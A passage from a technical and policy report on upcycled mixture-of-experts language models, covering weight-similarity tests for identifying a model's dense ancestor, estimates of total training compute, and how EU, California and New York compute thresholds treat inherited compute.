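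| MiniCPM-MoE-8x2B | MiniCPM-2B | 150 | 0.42 | 11.4 |

Even the lowest of these similarities is far above the 0.015 for the most similar unrelated pair. It is also slightly higher than the 0.38 for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a dense model that Alibaba trained on a further 5.5 trillion tokens. The attention weights of upcycled models evidently stay recognizable for a long time.

But ten pairs are a small sample, and seven of them come from the LLaMA-MoE series. Three of those seven are fine-tuned versions of three others and have exactly the same AWM and HuRef scores as them, so they add almost no evidence. The benchmark also consists mostly of models whose developers openly named the ancestor. The exception is Mixtral, whose ancestry the benchmark counts as known although the expert weights only make it very likely.

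Every model in the unrelated pairs is dense, so the benchmark can't show how often AWM or Spanner would falsely link a mixture-of-experts model to a dense one. MDIR has more evidence on this point. Zhang and Goldstein compared 25 models pair by pair, including dense models and several mixtures, and report that the results agreed with all the known relationships. Two of the mixtures, Moonlight-16B-A3B and Kimi K2, were trained from scratch.

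### A match in attention is not a match in the experts

Neither AWM nor MDIR can prove that a developer copied a feed-forward layer into the experts. AWM never uses the experts' weights, and the MDIR results for Qwen1.5-MoE come from the embeddings and attention. If a developer kept a dense model's embeddings and attention but started every expert from random values, both tests would give the same results just after conversion as they would for standard upcycling.

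Spanner includes the experts but combines them with attention in a single distance. In the same example, the attention subspaces overlap completely and the feed-forward subspaces hardly at all, so the distance is about 1.05 (a cosine of about 0.5). This is far below the 1.57 of unrelated models, and a fully copied model could drift to the same distance.

Summing over experts can also hide a mix of copied and new ones. If four of a layer's eight experts are exact copies and the other four are random, the layer's feed-forward tables would have a cosine of about 0.89 with the ancestor's. Mild drift in all eight experts would give a similar cosine.

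An examiner can reduce the first of these problems by calculating Spanner's distance from the feed-forward layers alone. When Ritch tried this on 117 models, AUROC fell only from 0.9955 to 0.9928. The distance would still be a sum over neurons, so proving copying requires matching individual neurons to the ancestor's.

Even a match between embeddings doesn't prove that they were copied. Zhang and Goldstein removed the embeddings of Qwen2.5-0.5B, switched to a different tokenizer and trained new embeddings from zero. The rest of the model started from its inherited weights and was trained at the same time. After 1.6 billion tokens, MDIR found no significant match with the original embeddings. After 3.3 billion it matched 828 of the 896 channels correctly, and after 4.8 billion it matched all of them. The inherited layers had evidently forced the new embeddings into the old channel order. A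 positive result therefore shows that some part of the network descends from the other model, but not which part.

Whole-model tests remain useful as a first step. Ritch estimates that Spanner could compare all pairs among 1,000 models with 8 billion weights each, about half a million comparisons, in about 17 hours for $30, while AWM would need 86 days. An examiner with one suspect model needs only 1,000 comparisons, which would take AWM about four hours.

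The tests also provide information required for neuron matching. MDIR can recover which layers correspond, as it did for SOLAR-10.7B, a model made from the first 24 and the last 24 layers of Mistral 7B. If someone has rotated the hidden state, the examiner can apply the rotation U to the ancestor's feed-forward weights before matching neurons. U is computed from the embeddings alone, so applying it does not systematically make unrelated neurons look more alike.

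### Direction of descent and deliberate disguise

Like neuron matching, all three tests give the same result whichever model came first, and they can match a model to a relative of its true ancestor. Zeng and colleagues list Qwen-1.8B as the source of Qwen1.5-MoE, while Zhang and Goldstein name Qwen1.5-1.8B, and each team found a very strong match with the model it named. If the two dense models are related, both tests would find a match whichever one Alibaba had copied.

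Distances between models can sometimes identify the parent among several related models. Ritch found eight models on Hugging Face that named Qwen3-1.7B as their parent. Their distance to it was 0.287, but their distance to its base version was at most 0.004, so the base version is much more likely to be the parent. The differences are rarely this clear after long training, and Zhang and Goldstein say that MDIR can't yet determine which of several related models is closest.

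Ritch did not test Spanner against anyone trying to evade detection. Because Spanner ignores the router, a developer could add random experts that the router never selects. They would only take up memory, but Spanner would still count their neurons. With eight copied experts and 56 unused ones, the cosine between the feed-forward tables and the ancestor's would fall from 1 to about 0.73. The attention layers would still match, and an examiner could also run text through the model and exclude any expert that receives no tokens.

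### Spectral methods

Another group of tests, several of them published in 2026, summarizes each weight matrix by its singular values. Reordering and rotation don't affect these values, so the tests need no matching. The tests differ in whether they account for experts.

GhostSpec uses only combinations of attention weights, so it gives no information about the experts. The Trace method of Chen and colleagues computes the overall size of each matrix and correlates the sequence of sizes across layers, but it is defined for layers with one gate, one up and one down matrix. On the AWM benchmark, Ritch measured an AUROC of 0.959 for Trace, which found only two thirds of the related pairs at the 1% limit.

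Zhang, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Signatures of Large Language Models*, do include experts in their comparison. They describe each matrix by one number, which measures how quickly its largest squared singular values fall off, and average that number over all the experts in a layer. They count two models as similar if these averages rise and fall together from layer to layer. Averaging removes any difference between experts, so the method can't show whether some are copies and others are new.

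Zhang and colleagues report results for only one mixture-of-experts model, Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE, whose origin is in dispute. Its similarity to Qwen2.5-14B was 0.91, compared with 0.30 for Qwen1.5-14B and 0.04 for Llama 2 13B. They treat this as a correct identification of the source. But the same study found a similarity of 0.92 between Llama 2 7B and the original LLaMA 7B, which they list as unrelated. A score of 0.91 therefore can't establish descent, and the test has not yet been tried on a mixture-of-experts model whose ancestor is known.

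## How much training compute an upcycled model embodies

After identifying a model's dense ancestor, an examiner works out the total compute used to train the model. Governments use this figure to decide which models fall under their strictest rules. For an upcycled model, the total is the inherited compute, which the original developer used to train the dense ancestor, plus the compute used for training after conversion.

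### The standard estimate

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training performs. The usual estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of weights each token uses and D is the number of training tokens. As a token passes through the model, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. Computing the gradients takes about twice as many operations, which makes six per weight in all.

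The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this formula for dense models, with N as the total number of weights. For a mixture of experts, *Scaling Laws for Upcycling Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Liew, Kato and Takase, 2025) counts only the active weights, the ones a token uses.

Copying weights takes almost no computation, so the estimate for an upcycled model is the sum of its two training stages:

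C ≈ 6 × N₁ × D₁ + 6 × N₂ × D₂

The first term covers the dense ancestor's training and the second covers the mixture's. A model with a longer training history needs more terms. *Beyond Sunk Costs* (2025), for example, describes a way to enlarge a trained model that already has experts. In that case, the first term uses the ancestor's active weights.

### Qwen2-57B-A14B

According to *Qwen2 Technical Report* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), Alibaba made Qwen2-57B-A14B from the dense model Qwen2-7B, which it had trained on 7 trillion tokens, and then trained the new model on another 4.5 trillion. The new model has 57 billion weights, and each token uses 14 billion of them.

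| Stage | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Dense ancestor | 6 × 7 billion × 7 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ |
| After conversion | 6 × 14 billion × 4.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10²³ |
| Total | | 6.7 × 10²³ |

Counting only the second stage would miss 44% of the total compute. This mistake is easy to make because the report's table of model sizes lists 4.5 trillion training tokens for the mixture and 7 trillion for the dense model.

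The formula leaves out the work of comparing tokens with each other in attention. Including it would add about 6% for Qwen2-7B, which had a context of 4,096 tokens during most of its training. Using all 57 billion weights for the second stage would cause a much larger error, giving 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations for that stage, four times the correct number.

Yang and colleagues also re-initialized half of the weights in each expert, but that fraction is a poor guide to how much of the ancestor's compute was lost. Each layer of the mixture has 184,320 expert neurons, compared with 18,944 in the ancestor's layer, so every original neuron had nine or ten copies. If the developers replaced whole neurons at random, fewer than one in 500 of the originals would have lost all its copies. There is no accepted way to discount inherited compute for this kind of damage, so the plain sum is the best available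 figure.

### From one percent to more than the ancestor

The share of training compute inherited from the dense model varies widely among upcycled models. In the original experiments by Komatsuzaki and colleagues, the extra training used about half as much compute as training the dense model, so about two thirds of the total was inherited.

The dense ancestor can account for a far higher share of the compute. Vavre, He and colleagues (2024), in *Llama 3 Meets MoE*, converted Meta's dense model Llama 3 8B into a mixture with eight experts per layer, two of which are used for each token. They trained the mixture on only 100 billion tokens, which took about 7.1 × 10²¹ operations with 11.8 billion active weights. Meta had trained the dense model on about 15 trillion tokens, which took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations.

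| Upcycled model | Later stage relative to the ancestor's training | Inherited share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B with eight experts | 1% | 99% |
| T5 models of Komatsuzaki and colleagues | About 50% | About 67% |
| Qwen2-57B-A14B | 129% | 44% |

Vavre and colleagues say their run took less than 1% of typical pretraining compute. They compare its 11,000 GPU hours (hours of use of one graphics processor) with the 1.6 million they estimate it would take to train the same mixture from scratch on all of Llama 3's data.

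A second estimate of the number of operations comes from multiplying those hours by the processors' peak speed and the share of that speed they achieve. Vavre and colleagues measured a share of 39.4% for their main settings on processors with a peak of 989 trillion operations a second, so 11,000 hours comes to 1.5 × 10²² operations, twice the estimate from weights and tokens. They measured the 39.4% on 128 processors but trained on 512, so the full run may have been less efficient. Even with good documentation, two standard methods can disagree by a factor of two, but the disagreement hardly matters here because the later stage is so small.

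### When the ancestor's training stops helping

The sum records how many operations developers performed, but operations spent on the ancestor don't necessarily improve the finished model as much as operations spent on the mixture. Liew and colleagues measured the difference. They trained dense models with 15 million to 1 billion weights, converted them after various numbers of tokens, and trained the resulting mixtures for various further lengths. For mixtures with eight experts and two per token, the prediction error (lower is better) followed

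L = A × D₁^(−α₁) × D₂^(−α₂ + α₃ ln D₁) + B × N₁^(−β) + E

The first term falls as either stage gets longer, the second falls as the model gets larger, and E is the error that no amount of training removes. The fitted values are A = 16.3, α₁ = 0.043, α₂ = 0.085, α₃ = 0.0008, B = 8.53, β = 0.112 and E = 0.165.

The unusual part of the formula is α₃, which means that the mixture learns more slowly the longer its ancestor has trained. If the ancestor trained on 100 billion tokens, each doubling of the later stage lowers the first term by 4.4%, compared with 10.6% for the corresponding term in a mixture trained from random weights. Liew and colleagues suggest that copies of a thoroughly trained layer are already near a good solution and diverge less easily. They have no theoretical explanation for the term's exact form, but including it cut the formula's error for one of these mixtures from 0.0095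 to 0.0031.

An upcycled model therefore starts with lower error than a model trained from random weights, but improves more slowly. The next table applies the fitted formulas to an ancestor with 1 billion weights that trained on 100 billion tokens. The second column gives the amount of training a mixture of the same design would need to reach the same error from random weights.

| Tokens after upcycling | Tokens needed from scratch |
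|---|---|
| 1 billion | 3.6 billion |
| 10 billion | 16 billion |
| 50 billion | 50 billion |
| 100 billion | 85 billion |
| 300 billion | 200 billion |

After about 50 billion tokens, starting from the ancestor no longer gives any advantage, and beyond that point it gives a worse mixture than training from scratch. Small changes in the fitted values could move this point by a factor of two. At that point, the upcycled model's total training compute, including the ancestor's, is 1.1 × 10²¹ operations, more than half of them inherited. A mixture trained from scratch would be equally good after 5 × 10²⁰ operations, so the total overstates the compute needed for this quality by about a factor of two.

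Liew and colleagues also calculate the number of tokens at which a mixture trained from scratch matches an upcycled one, when the from-scratch mixture, the upcycled model and its dense ancestor are each trained on that number. For a mixture built from a model with 1 billion weights, the number is 4 billion. They conclude that a developer who has no dense model should train the mixture from scratch.

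The crossing point differs in other studies. Komatsuzaki and colleagues found that a language model trained from scratch caught up only after using about 120% of the ancestor's training budget. In the Allen Institute's OLMoE study, the model trained from scratch caught up after less training than the ancestor had received. Liew and colleagues argue that such results are compatible, because the benefit of upcycling depends on model size and the length of both stages.

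Their formula is not reliable for the much larger models that regulators care about. Their largest mixtures had 7 billion weights, and their longest runs used a few hundred billion tokens. For the Llama 3 conversion, the formula implies that a mixture trained from scratch would be as good after only 240 billion tokens, which is hard to believe because the converted model answers 64% of MMLU questions correctly. For those larger models too, inherited compute is probably worth most when the later stage is short.

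### Three ways to get the total wrong

Leaving out the compute inherited from the dense model underestimates the total by 44% for Qwen2-57B-A14B and by 99% for the Llama 3 conversion. The size of this error can't be inferred from the finished model's architecture, because a Mixtral-style model could have had a long or short second stage of training.

Adding up the compute of a family of models can introduce a second error. Qwen2-7B embodies 2.9 × 10²³ operations and Qwen2-57B-A14B embodies 6.7 × 10²³. Each figure is correct, but their sum of 9.7 × 10²³ counts the dense model's training twice. Alibaba performed only 6.7 × 10²³ operations to make both. The error grows with the number of descendants. If ten companies upcycled one public model, adding their totals would count its training ten times, although that training happened only once.

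The third error, unlike the first, overestimates compute. An analyst who doesn't know about the upcycling may assume the mixture trained from scratch, at its full size, for as long as a comparable model would. For Qwen2-57B-A14B, applying 14 billion active weights to all 11.5 trillion tokens gives 9.7 × 10²³ FLOP, which is 44% too high because the first 7 trillion tokens trained a model with half as many active weights. For the Llama 3 conversion, assuming 15 trillion tokens from scratch gives 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, compared with 7.3 × 10²³ for the two actual training stages.

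Training compute is even harder to estimate for closed models, because outsiders can't inspect the weights and have to guess both the number of active weights and the number of training tokens.

### What weights can contribute to the estimate

N₂ is easy to find for a model with public weights. In Qwen2-57B-A14B, each token passes through 16 experts of 2,560 neurons in each of the 28 layers, using 12.3 billion weights. Attention, the embeddings and the output layer add 1.9 billion, for a total of 14.2 billion, which agrees with the published figure of 14 billion.

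The weights don't record D₁ or D₂. But a match between experts and a dense model can often establish ancestry, and if the ancestor's developer published its training token count, the examiner can use it to calculate a minimum for the descendant's total compute. For example, a proven copy of the finished Llama 3 8B embodies at least 7.2 × 10²³ operations, regardless of later training. The minimum is less secure if the true source could be an earlier checkpoint or a close relative of the matched model.

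Mixtral's experts almost certainly come from Mistral 7B or a model very close to it, but Mistral AI hasn't published the number of training tokens for either Mistral 7B or Mixtral, so both terms of the sum remain unknown.

How far the experts have drifted is a poor substitute for D₂ because drift depends on the learning rates, not the number of operations, as NVIDIA's runs with Nemotron 2B showed. A similarity near 0.6 makes a very short second stage unlikely, but converting it into a number of operations would require the learning rates and the batch size. A developer who disclosed those would probably disclose the number of tokens too.

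### The European rules

The EU's AI Act and the Commission's guidelines set two thresholds for training compute. A model trained with more than 10²³ operations that can generate language, or images or video from text, normally counts as a general-purpose AI model. Its provider, the organization that puts it on the EU market, must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The first draft of the guidelines set this threshold at 10²², according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, and the provider must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

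The European Commission counts inherited compute toward the higher threshold. When a developer builds a model from existing weights, "for example through weight initialisation", the total includes all the compute used to train those weights. Upcycling fits this description, and the passage has no exception for weights from another company. In distillation, where a new model learns to imitate an older model's outputs, the provider may leave out the compute used to train the older model.

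It is less clear whether the ancestor's training compute counts toward the lower threshold, which covers compute "directly contributing to parameter updates in the model". Updates to the ancestor's weights may not be updates "in" the upcycled model. They probably are if one company makes both models, because the Commission treats everything a provider does after the start of the large pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle. Read literally, that would make Qwen2-7B and Qwen2-57B-A14B a single model. But the second run, of 4.5 trillion tokens, might count as a large pretraining run of its own, which would make them separate models.

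Counting the ancestor's compute doesn't change how Qwen2-57B-A14B is classified. Its later stage alone exceeds 10²³ operations, and the full 6.7 × 10²³ is about 7% of the threshold for systemic risk. Omitting the ancestor would still break the Commission's accuracy rule, under which estimates should be within 30% of the reported figure. The reported figure would be 3.8 × 10²³, and 30% above that is 4.9 × 10²³, well below the true total.

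### Upcycling another company's model in Europe

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the change used more than a third of the original model's training compute. Its guidelines mention fine-tuning as one kind of modification but don't limit the term to it, so upcycling should count as a modification too.

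Under this test, a company that had turned Alibaba's Qwen2-7B into Qwen2-57B-A14B would be a provider, since the upcycling stage took 129% as much compute as training the original. NVIDIA's stage for the Llama 3 conversion took 1%, which is far below the threshold. Komatsuzaki and colleagues found upcycling most effective at 10% to 60% of the original model's training compute, a range that extends both below and above the threshold. A new provider's duties cover only its own changes and the data it used for them, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

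Inherited compute also matters if a third company trains the upcycled model further, because the limit for that training is a third of the upcycled model's compute, including what it inherited. For Qwen2-57B-A14B, a third of 6.7 × 10²³ operations is about 2.7 trillion tokens. A company that overlooked the ancestor would start from 3.8 × 10²³ operations and put the limit at 1.5 trillion tokens. If the company neither knows the upcycled model's compute nor can estimate it, the limit for a model without systemic risk falls to a third of 10²³ operations. For Mixtral, which has 13 billion active weights, that would be about 430 billion tokens.

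The two European tests would interact if both stages of Qwen2-57B-A14B had been 20 times as large. The ancestor would have taken 5.9 × 10²⁴ operations and the later stage 7.6 × 10²⁴, each below 10²⁵, but the total of 1.3 × 10²⁵ is above it. If Alibaba had done all the training, it would have to notify the Commission. If another company had done the second stage, that company would exceed the one-third limit and become the provider. It would also face the duties for systemic risk, because it has to count the compute used to train the inherited weights.

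The guidelines work less well when the second stage is short. Suppose a company starts with another developer's model that took 8 × 10²⁴ operations to train and adds 2.5 × 10²⁴. The upcycled model embodies 1.05 × 10²⁵, which exceeds the threshold, but the addition is only 31% of the original, so the company doesn't become a provider under the indicative test. The original developer's model is below the threshold. Unless the Commission finds that the change was significant despite its size, or designates the model on other grounds, nobody has the duties that the total would normally trigger.

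The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. It has been able to impose fines since August 2, 2026. Providers of models on the market before August 2, 2025, such as Qwen2, have until August 2027 to comply. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the Commission's AI Office expects to keep relying mainly on technical discussions with companies.

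### California and New York

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. AGORA, a database of AI laws, has an unofficial copy of the text, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The count must include the original training run and any "material modifications" the developer later makes to an existing foundation model, such as fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* also describes the count as cumulative. The definition doesn't mention upcycling, but turning a dense model into a mixture of experts and training it further is plainly a material modification, so the inherited compute should count toward the model's total.

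The duties, however, fall on a "frontier developer", which must also have used, or intend to use, enough compute to meet the threshold. The most natural reading is that the developer must perform that computation itself. On that reading, a company that upcycles another's model could own a frontier model without being a frontier developer.

Qwen2-57B-A14B's training compute is only 0.7% of the threshold, so the law does not cover it. If both stages were 200 times as large, the ancestor would take 5.9 × 10²⁵ operations and the later stage 7.6 × 10²⁵, for a total of 1.3 × 10²⁶, which is above the threshold. A company that did both stages would be a frontier developer and would have to publish a transparency report and report critical safety incidents. If its annual revenue were above $500 million, it would also have to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. If two companies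 each did one stage, both would be below the threshold, and on the natural reading of the law neither would have these duties. Under the European guidelines, the second company would be fully covered in the equivalent case with smaller numbers.

A court could also decide that the second company "used" the ancestor's compute by building on it. The definition of a frontier developer refers back to the law's count of a model's compute, which includes the original run. But this reading would stretch the ordinary meaning of "used". It would also cover a small company that spent almost nothing building on a very large public model, which is hard to reconcile with the legislature's stated aim of avoiding burdens on smaller companies behind the frontier.

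Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended one on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, published in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed and replaced the earlier text. It has the same threshold as California's law, 10²⁶ operations, and the same words about modifications to a preceding foundation model, so a company that upcycles its own model must include the compute inherited from the original.

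Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only use, host or build applications on others' models are not frontier developers. That exclusion wouldn't cover a company that upcycles another company's model, because the company also trains the model. Whether it counts as a frontier developer depends on whether its own operations have to reach the compute threshold. New York will probably answer that question the same way as California, because its wording on modifications and its $500 million revenue limit match California's.

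| Threshold | If the company trained the ancestor | If another company trained the ancestor | Qwen2-57B-A14B's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model, 10²³ | Inherited compute probably counts | The company is a provider if its stage exceeds a third of the ancestor's compute | 6.7 times the threshold |
| EU, systemic risk, 10²⁵ | Inherited compute counts | It counts once the company is a provider | 7% of the threshold |
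| California, 10²⁶ | Inherited compute counts | It counts for the model, but probably not for the company | 0.7% of the threshold |
| New York, 10²⁶ | Inherited compute counts | Probably as in California | 0.7% of the threshold |

### Whether inherited compute should count

The compute used to train the original dense model should be counted mainly because the upcycled model's abilities depend on it. Without examples in the prompt, Llama 3 8B scored 62.1% on MMLU, and the upcycled version scored 64.1% after a stage that took 1% as much compute. With five examples, the score fell from 65.2% to 64.0%. Nearly everything the upcycled model could do had come with the copied weights. If a compute threshold excluded the original training, the upcycled model would count as one trained with very little compute. A company could also easily avoid the threshold by training a dense model to just below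 the limit, converting it to a mixture of experts and starting the count again from zero.

One argument for excluding the ancestor's compute is that another organization supplied it. A company that upcycles a public model didn't choose the ancestor's data or pay for its training, and may have no way to find out how long the training took. Its budget may be a hundredth of the original developer's. If regulators use compute partly to identify organizations with the money and staff to carry out safety work, counting inherited compute would lead them to the wrong organization.

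The results of Liew and colleagues also suggest that, even when one company did all the training, the sum can overstate what a model gained from it, by a factor of two in the example above. But the correction depends on the model's size and the length of both stages, and no one has measured it at the scale of the legal thresholds. Regulators who want a simple limit are better off with a sum that is sometimes too high than with a discount that developers could dispute in every case.

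The arguments about capability and spending can be reconciled because they concern different decisions. Inherited compute should count toward the total that determines whether a model is powerful enough to need special care. Who has to provide that care can depend on how much compute each company added, as in the European one-third test. California instead makes any duty conditional on the developer's own spending, so two companies can probably produce a frontier model together without either being responsible for it.

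By January 1, 2027, and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions, taking into account whether outsiders can verify who is covered. For upcycled models with public weights, outsiders can already check the number of active weights and often the ancestor. They would still need developers to publish the number of training tokens for each stage and which company carried it out.
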